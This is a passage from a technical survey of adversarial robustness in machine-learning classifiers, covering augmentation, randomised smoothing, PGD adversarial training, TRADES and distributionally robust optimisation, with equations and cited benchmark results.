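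$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

A model with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss, because an average can't exceed the maximum, but the reverse isn't always true. Suppose a spam message has 1,000 possible rewrites and the filter blocks 999 of them. A random rewrite gets through 0.1% of the time, but a spammer who finds the one the filter misses gets through every time.

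If r gives equal weight to k possible changes and the loss is never negative, the worst loss is at most k times the average. When k is small, a low average is therefore good evidence that the worst loss is also low. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even an attacker who can only raise or lower each value by a fixed amount has 2³⁰⁷² choices, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

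The problem is worse in high dimensions, where almost all random noise points in directions that don't matter. For example, a linear classifier has a flat decision boundary. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's d values, only the part of the noise perpendicular to that boundary can cause an error. That part has standard deviation σ regardless of d, while the total length of the noise is about σ√d, which grows with d.

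*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through the case of a linear model that makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an input, where the noise has σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original input. Typical noise is shorter than that in three dimensions, with a length of 0.17, but in 3,072 dimensions its length is 5.54. The model then handles 99% of the random changes correctly but still fails on a chosen change less than a twentieth as long. When the researchers measured real image classifiers, most results were close to this linear prediction.

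Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar ratio holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Random noise then has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to cause an error, or about 55 times as long for CIFAR-10. Even an attacker confined to a random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions can fool a linear classifier with a change about ten times as long as the worst-case change.

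Training with noise could in principle move errors farther from the images, but the error rate on noisy images would have to fall almost to zero. A classical inequality that Ford and colleagues apply implies that this rate must be below about 3 in 10 million for the typical noisy image to be at least 0.5 from an error when σ = 0.1. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained on noise with σ = 0.15, classified only 77.5% of test images correctly with the same noise added.

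Robey and colleagues measured the gap between average and worst case. They trained on CIFAR-10 and allowed changes of up to 8/255 per value. The last column gives the share of test images that the model classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random changes | Accuracy under PGD | At least 99% of random changes handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
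| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

Random augmentation gave almost no protection against PGD. Probabilistically robust learning, which Robey and colleagues propose, samples random changes to each image and trains on the small share with the highest loss. As intended, the model withstood nearly all random changes to almost nine images in ten, but PGD still found an error for more than 99% of images.

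Ford and colleagues found that training on stronger Gaussian noise, with σ up to 0.4, made models moderately more robust, although adversarial training helped more. Their noise was up to about 22 times as strong as that of Robey and colleagues, which probably explains much of the difference between the two groups' results. The benefit also depended on the kind of change. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, noise training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it on foggy images from 60% to 54%.

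### Kinds of augmentation

Random noise, crops and rotations are label-preserving changes, meaning the defender assumes that they don't alter the correct label. For example, a slightly rotated image of a cat still shows a cat. This assumption limits how large the changes can be, because rotating a 6 until it looks like a 9 while keeping the label "6" would teach the model a wrong label.

Mixing methods change the label along with the input. Mixup blends two training examples, with a random weight λ between 0 and 1:

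$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a cat image and a dog image in a 70:30 ratio and labels the result "70% cat, 30% dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and sets the label proportions by area. Both methods encourage the model's output to change gradually between training examples. Neither searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, so a low average loss on mixed images is again weak evidence of how the model handles the worst small change. Mixing can also dilute poisoned examples.

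Stored attacks are different because an attack algorithm did look for errors, but only in an earlier model.

### Rotations and shifts

If the argument about dimensions is right, random augmentation should do better when the attacker controls only a few numbers. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested such a case in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction, so it had only three numbers to choose. The researchers could therefore attack by brute force, trying all 775 combinations of 31 rotations and five shifts along each axis.

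They compared three ways of training:

- *Standard training* used the usual procedure for each dataset, which for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already included random crops.
- *Random augmentation* applied one random rotation and shift from the attacker's range to each image at every step.
- *Worst-of-ten training* drew ten random rotations and shifts, ran the current model on all ten, and trained on the one with the highest loss.

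Worst-of-ten training is a rough form of robust optimisation, since the change it chooses depends on the current model. It draws changes from the same range as random augmentation, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of choosing the worst change. The table also includes MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Random change | Worst of 775 changes |
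|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST, worst of ten | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
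| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random augmentation produced most of the gain in accuracy under attack. It raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the brute-force attack by 56 points, and training on the worst of ten random changes added another 10. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised accuracy under attack by less than 2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, while worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. Random crops had already helped on ImageNet, where accuracy under attack was only 16.52% without them.

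Even when an attacker has only three numbers to choose, a model can be accurate on average and still do badly in the worst case. The augmented CIFAR-10 model classified 91% of randomly changed images correctly, but its accuracy fell by about a third when the attacker chose the rotation and shift. Training on a wider range than the attacker's (rotations up to 40 degrees and shifts up to about 13%) raised accuracy under attack only slightly, to 61.69%.

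Worst-of-ten training needs ten evaluations of the model for each update and took about six times as long as random augmentation. Engstrom and colleagues did not give random augmentation six times as many updates, so some of its deficit might disappear in a longer run.

The usual gradient-based attack left the augmented ImageNet model's accuracy at 66.05%, about the same as with no attack, while brute force reduced it to 32.90%. The loss rises and falls many times as an image turns, so an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. Training against small pixel changes did not protect a CIFAR-10 model either, and its accuracy was only 6.02% under the brute-force attack.

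### Stored attacks against fresh ones

Training on stored attacks might give the benefits of adversarial training with less computation. Rivas and Frank (2026) tested this in a control experiment in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, a study of fairness. Their models use personal records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker can change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, but not categories such as occupation. A budget of 0.2 means the attacker can shift each numeric field by up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

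For the stored version, the researchers trained an ordinary model, froze it, and used PGD to make ten attacked copies of the training data. They then trained a new model on the clean data and the copies. For the fresh version, they recomputed the attacks against the current model throughout training. To test each finished model, they attacked it directly. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on high earners and on low earners, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The results are for a small neural network with one hidden layer.

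| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 | Attack success at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.27% | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% | 11.63% |
| Stored attacks | 78.61% | 34.12% | 13.17% | 4.45% | 78.77% |
| Fresh attacks | 77.53% | 76.61% | 75.55% | 74.20% | 1.86% |

The model trained on stored attacks did far worse under attack than the model with no defence. It also had the highest clean accuracy of the three, so testing on clean data alone would not have revealed the weakness. Logistic regression showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. At a budget of 0.2, it scored 40.38% with stored attacks, 68.82% with standard training and 72.54% with fresh attacks.

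Stored attacks become outdated because they depend on the weights of the frozen model. As the new model learns to classify them correctly, its decision boundary moves, and different changes now cause errors. The training set contains no examples of these changes. Stopping RAD after its first round would have the same effect, because RAD doesn't attack the new model and expose its new weakness until the second round.

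Staleness explains why the defence might not help, but not why it did harm. The harm probably arose because the stored attacks reveal the label. Against a linear model, the best attack moves a given field in one direction for every low earner and in the opposite direction for every high earner, so a new model can lower its loss by using the shift to predict the label. At test time, the attacker produces the opposite shift, which leads the model to predict the wrong label. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation, but it fits the scores far below 50%.

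The researchers kept only averages for the stored-attack models, so no one can check how much individual runs varied or pair them with runs of the other methods. They also left out these models' fairness figures because they failed a consistency check. The other two methods varied by less than half a point between runs at a budget of 0.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 62 points. But the result covers only one dataset and attacks from a single frozen model, and attacks from several different models might have revealed less.

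Stored attacks can also work. Dyrmishi and colleagues used them to harden a Windows malware detector in a single round of retraining. The attacker had to keep the program working, which may leave fewer new ways to evade the detector once retraining has blocked the first ones.

### Voting over random changes

Random changes can also help after training. Engstrom and colleagues had the model classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each input and return the most common label. On CIFAR-10, this voting raised accuracy under the brute-force attack from 58.90% to 69.65% for the model trained with random augmentation. The best combination, voting with worst-of-ten training on the wider range, reached 81.52%.

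For models with standard training, voting raised accuracy under attack from 31.42% to 40.21% on ImageNet but only from about 3% to 8% on CIFAR-10, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points. On MNIST, voting reduced accuracy under attack.

Measured gains from randomness at test time also need careful checking. Ford and colleagues list several published defences that altered the input before classification, including random resizing and padding. Later work showed that these defences did not improve robustness. They disrupted the gradients that standard attacks rely on, so the attacks failed to find errors that were still there. A proof would settle whether a gain is real, and one exists for one kind of random noise.

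### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same within some distance of an input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise.

1. Train a base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
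2. To classify an input x, add fresh noise of the same strength many times and run the base classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label, and calculate from the counts how far the input could move without changing that label.

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

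$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with a probability of 90%. The runner-up can't have a higher probability than 1 − p_A, and substituting that value gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

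The proof for two classes rests on how much the noise overlaps. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too, and for a small δ the old and new clouds largely coincide. Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier, among all those that give the top label to 90% of the old cloud, gives it to the smallest share of the new one. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. For that classifier, the probability of the top label after the change is

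$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the correct class's share of the vote from 90% to 61%, so the majority vote is still correct. At a length of 0.64, the share falls to 50% and the guarantee no longer holds.

The same formula gives the distance to the nearest error in the linear example of Ford and colleagues, where an error rate in noise showed how close an error must be. For the vote, the worst base classifier is linear, so the formula gives the minimum distance to any change in the vote's label. The guarantee covers only the vote, and the base classifier alone may still fail on tiny changes. Averaging over noise is enough here because the defender deploys the average itself as the classifier.

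The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained without noisy images usually classifies them badly, so the theorem gives it no useful radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothing with and without noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise and a limit on the L1 length, the sum of the absolute changes. At an L1 radius of 0.5, smoothing certified 69.8% of images with augmentation and 10.2% without it, which is about the level of guessing.

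### What the guarantee costs

No one can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images this way.

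Fewer samples give a smaller certified radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses this reduction with a normal approximation, which also works for the example above. If 90% of the sampled copies there have the top label, 100,000 samples certify a radius of about 0.63 and 1,000 samples about 0.56. Large radii need far more samples, since the certified radius stays just under 4σ even if all 100,000 copies agree.

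Classifying an image is much faster without certification. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker could also force abstentions by moving an input close to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because noise strong enough to give a large radius hides detail that the classifier needs. The 2019 ImageNet results show this trade-off. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

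| L2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These guarantees cover only L2 changes. Cohen and colleagues proved that the region Gaussian smoothing can certify from the class probabilities alone is exactly an L2 ball. Against an attacker with an L-infinity limit, an L2 ball covers only very small changes. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so if the attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one brightness step. The guarantee covers a rotation only if it changes the pixels by less than the radius.

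Later work has mostly tried to enlarge the radius or reduce the sampling. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a method that adds adversarial training to the noise augmentation and achieved the largest L2 radii of its time, so the two approaches can reinforce each other. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote directly and calibrates its predictions once. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that take less computation. Their guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs rather than for each input.

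*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the highest recent figures, with 86.1% of CIFAR-10 images certified at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, where conventional smoothing with uniform noise reached 29.2%. Its method also made certification nearly ten times as fast. These figures are not comparable with the L2 results on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 is an easier dataset and an L1 limit restricts the attacker more than an L2 limit of the same size. The method replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network around each input, so its certificates depend on the accuracy of that approximation, whereas the original theorem makes no assumption about the network.

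## Robust optimisation: training for the worst allowed change

Stored attacks go out of date because the model changes and they don't. Robust optimisation avoids this by training on the worst-case objective, in which the attack changes whenever the model does:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

In the inner maximum, the parameters θ are fixed and the attacker looks for the change δ in the allowed set Δ that most raises the loss on one example. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after the attacker has chosen δ. Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in statistics from 1939 onwards, and Mądry and colleagues made this objective the basis for training robust neural networks.

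If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. When the model is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A worst-case loss below 0.69 therefore guarantees that the model classifies the image correctly under every allowed change. The guarantee requires the true maximum loss, however, which an attack algorithm may fail to find.

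### The worst change to a linear model

For a linear model, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Let the score be w·x + b and the label y be +1 or −1. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. An L-infinity attacker can add a number δⱼ between −ε and ε to each feature, which changes the margin to

$$m+\sum_j y\,w_j\,\delta_j\ \ \ge\ \ m-\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|\ =\ m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

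The attacker does the most damage by moving each feature the full distance ε in the harmful direction, δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. The limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can move all of them this far at once. The worst change therefore lowers the margin by exactly ε times the L1 norm of the weights.

Suppose a linear model of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 8/255, the usual limit, can lower the margin by 0.96.

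If the loss is a decreasing function φ of the margin, the whole objective becomes an ordinary minimisation, with no attack algorithm:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi\big(m_i-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)$$

### Robustness and regularisation

The extra term resembles the penalty on large weights that standard training often includes (regularisation), but it is inside the loss. With the hinge loss of an SVM, max(0, 1 − m), an example adds nothing to the total if its margin is still at least 1 after the attack, whereas an ordinary penalty applies however large the margins are.

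Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence for a slightly different attacker, who has one budget c to divide among all the training examples:

$$\max_{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le c}\ \sum_{i}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)\ =\ c\lVert w\rVert_1+\sum_{i}\max(0,\,1-m_i)$$

The proof has two steps. Spending part of the budget on an example raises its hinge loss by at most that part times ‖w‖₁, so the total can't rise by more than c‖w‖₁. To reach this limit, the attacker spends the whole budget on an example that the model already gets wrong, where every further reduction of the margin adds to the loss. Such an example exists because the theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly.

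If the budget instead limits the L2 lengths of the changes, the penalty is on the L2 length of the weights. The result is essentially the standard SVM, so training one amounts to solving a robust optimisation problem.

However, this doesn't make a weight penalty a substitute for adversarial training. An attacker can alter every message at test time, so each input needs its own budget. If each of n examples has a budget of c, the total disturbance can reach nc, and Xu and colleagues consider a penalty of that size far too conservative for ordinary noise. All four PDF malware detectors were SVMs, and three had little resistance to EvadeML before retraining.

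### Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

No formula gives the worst change for a neural network, so the defender has to search for it. In Mądry and colleagues' version, each training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the allowed distance of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every colour value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
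3. Project the result back into the allowed set. For an L-infinity limit, this means clipping any value that is more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels.

Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent (PGD). In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

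On a linear model, a single step of size ε would find the worst allowed change. On a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so PGD takes several smaller steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Unlike RAD, the procedure discards each attack after one update.

PGD could easily get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attacker relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. More searching did find some more errors, as their MNIST model's accuracy fell from 93.2% against one run of 40 steps to 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each.

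### Why the gradient at the worst input works

Step 5 treats the attacked images as ordinary training data. It isn't obvious that this is correct, because the worst change depends on the parameters. An update affects the worst-case loss directly and also by changing the attacker's response, and step 5 leaves out this second effect.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result from 1967, gives conditions under which ignoring the response is harmless. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example and h(θ) its maximum over δ. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, and that a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

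$$\nabla h(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

Since δ* is already the attacker's best choice, re-optimising it after a tiny update gains almost nothing compared with the update's direct effect. In the linear model, the derivative of the worst-case margin with respect to wⱼ is yxⱼ − ε sign(wⱼ), whether we differentiate the worst-case margin itself or first fix δⱼ at its worst value.

The theorem guarantees less when several changes tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated that a step against the gradient at any one of them would still lower the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

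Training on only one of two equally damaging attacks can leave a model more vulnerable to the other. Suppose attacks A and B produce the same loss in a model with two weights, and the gradient of the loss is (2, 1) under A and (−1, 1) under B. Training on A lowers the first weight by 2t and the second by t, for some small t. The loss under A falls by 5t, but the loss under B rises by t, so the attacker switches to B and does more damage than before. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses.

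Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for such a direction by combining the gradients of several attacks. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it made models robust faster than PGD did. However, PGD worked better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and the researchers said that current theory couldn't explain why. Evidently ties, though a gap in the theory, are not the main obstacle in practice.

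A search that misses the maximum is a more common problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then doesn't strictly apply, although adversarial training still works fairly well. Mądry and colleagues argue that one can shrink the allowed set to a region where the attack PGD found is the true maximum. The update then makes progress against that attack, but possibly not against others. Training can also stall if a suboptimal attack produces a gradient of zero, as in a case given in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

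### One-step attacks and the cost of better ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image. It is much cheaper than PGD, and training on it can appear to work extremely well. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. These are the results for their larger network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
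|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM was suspiciously more accurate under that attack than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, and the network can overfit to them. A slightly stronger attack finds the errors that FGSM misses. When the allowed change is small, the loss is often close to linear, so a single step is a reasonable approximation of the worst change.

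The collapse can happen late in training. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller network on FGSM. Its accuracy against 40-step PGD was 42.7% at the best point in training, which they chose using separate validation data, and 1.6% at the end.

Each attack step needs one gradient evaluation, so training with k steps takes k + 1 evaluations per image in each update, compared with one in standard training. FGSM takes two, the seven-step PGD recipe for CIFAR-10 takes eight, and the 40-step recipe that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST takes 41. At eight evaluations per image, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 400,000 evaluations.

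Larger networks add to the computation required. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to be robust than to be accurate on unaltered images. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, gave every image the same label.

### Maximising the loss and causing an error

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* describes adversarial training as a zero-sum game in which attacker and defender take turns and whatever one side gains, the other loses. Robey and colleagues object that researchers set up the wrong game, because both sides care about the number of errors but in practice use cross-entropy as a smoother surrogate.

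The defender can limit errors by lowering cross-entropy because, suitably scaled, it is never less than the error count. But since it is only an upper bound, an attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

Their example is a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The correct class for the input (0, −1) is class 1, and the attacker can change the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8.

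| Change | Scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | Class 1 |
| Highest cross-entropy | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Class 1 |
| Best change for class 3 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3 |

The change with the highest loss leaves the answer correct, but a change with a lower loss causes an error. Cross-entropy rises when the scores of both wrong classes increase relative to the score of the right class, whereas an error requires only one of them to exceed it.

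Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class, their attack, BETA, searches for the change that maximises that class's lead over the true class, then keeps the most damaging of these changes. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked images, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The argument is right about attacks, but the claim that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" is too strong. If the attacker finds the highest cross-entropy, that value still bounds the worst-case error, and a value below 0.69 rules out errors. In the example the value is 0.97, so the defender knows an error is possible but hasn't found it. The objection matters most when worst-case losses stay high, as on CIFAR-10, where models misclassify about half the test images under attack.

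The example also needs three classes. With two, a decreasing loss depends only on the margin, so the change that raises the loss most is also the most likely to cause an error. But even with two classes, Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that for any convex loss, including the hinge and logistic losses, there are data distributions on which the worst-case loss can approach its minimum while the worst-case error does not.

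In the known counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, and the model's score is slightly positive everywhere except at the centre, where it is slightly negative. As the scores shrink towards zero, the worst-case loss approaches its minimum. Yet the attacker can make the model wrong every time by moving every positive example to the centre and leaving the negative ones alone, while a model that gave every input the same label would be right half the time.

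Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, showed that if the data has a probability density, a typical convex loss avoids this failure exactly when the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is essentially unique. For two bell curves with equal spread, this condition holds as long as ε is less than half the distance between their centres. It is still unclear how often it holds for realistic data, though Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the failures "rather atypical". The 2025 paper also bounds how quickly the error falls as the loss falls. In the simplest case, where some classifier makes no errors under attack, a hinge loss within 0.01 of its minimum implies a worst-case error of at most 1%.

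These theorems assume two classes, exact attacks and models that can represent any function, so they aren't conclusive for image classifiers. The experiments with BETA are more informative. The networks below were trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. "Best" means the point in training with the best validation result.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best | 40-step PGD, best | APGD, best | APGD, end of training |
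|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With the same number of steps, BETA hardly changed the best robust accuracy. It prevented most of the decline late in training, but stopping early gave PGD much the same benefit. BETA also needs far more computation. With ten classes, it runs a separate attack for each of nine classes, so ten steps take about 91 gradient evaluations per update, compared with 11 for PGD.

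The idea was more useful for testing. On nine of the strongest models from the RobustBench leaderboard, 30-step BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's estimate and ran about five times as fast.

### TRADES: an explicit price for robustness

Robust optimisation takes account of a model's performance on unaltered inputs only because "no change" is one of the attacker's options. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the errors under attack into those the model makes anyway and those it makes only when an attacker changes the input. For the spam filter with a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the first kind accounts for 10% of the emails and the second for 30%.

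TRADES has one term for each kind:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary clean loss. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much an attack can shift the model's predicted probabilities, whether or not the original predictions were right. The defender chooses λ, the weight on the second term. When λ is zero, this is standard training. When λ is very large, the model that minimises the loss is close to one that gives every input the same answer.

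In the experiments by Robey and colleagues, TRADES with λ = 5 had a clean accuracy of 81.64% at its best point, two points below PGD training. It scored about two points higher than PGD training under 40-step PGD but one point lower under APGD, so the loss of clean accuracy at this setting brought no clear gain in robustness. We can't judge the method as a whole from one value of λ, since its main attraction is that the defender can choose λ. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied a similar parameter in another training method. Raising that parameter increased robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy in both network sizes tested.

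### Distributionally robust optimisation

Adversarial training gives every example its own budget. DRO has a single budget for the whole distribution:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The adversary picks the worst distribution Q within distance ρ of the training sample. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later researchers instead considered distributions close to the observed data.

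The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of sand and finds the cheapest way to reshape one into the other:

$$W_1(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here π is a transport plan, which specifies how much probability moves from each point to every other point. The distance is the smallest average move length over all plans. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary could move every example by 0.1, or move 1% of them by 10 and leave the rest unchanged.

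The Wasserstein-infinity distance measures the longest move instead of the average. If it is limited to ρ, no example can move farther than ρ, so the adversary does best by making the worst allowed change to each one. With labels fixed, training against this adversary has the same objective as adversarial training, which is therefore a special case of DRO.

Finding the worst distribution directly is hard. In 2018, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi replaced the fixed budget with a price γ on movement:

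$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sup_{z}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(z),y_i\big)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z-x_i\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

In this version, the attacker can move an example any distance but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance, much like the simulated spammer in RAD. This still gives a guarantee for a fixed budget. Let sᵢ be the value of the supremum for example i. Moving that example to any point z produces a loss of at most sᵢ plus the penalty, which is γ times half the squared distance. If the average of half the squared distance is at most ρ, the average loss is therefore at most the average of the sᵢ plus γρ.

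The penalty γ also makes the search easier. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L. If γ is greater than L, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find, and Danskin's theorem applies. But a large penalty keeps the attacker close to the original data, so the method works best for small changes. It also needs a smooth network, which rules out ReLU units.

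In some cases, Wasserstein DRO reduces exactly to regularised training. For a linear model with the hinge or logistic loss, the worst expected loss within a W₁ distance of ρ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(m_i)+\rho\,\lVert w\rVert_*$$

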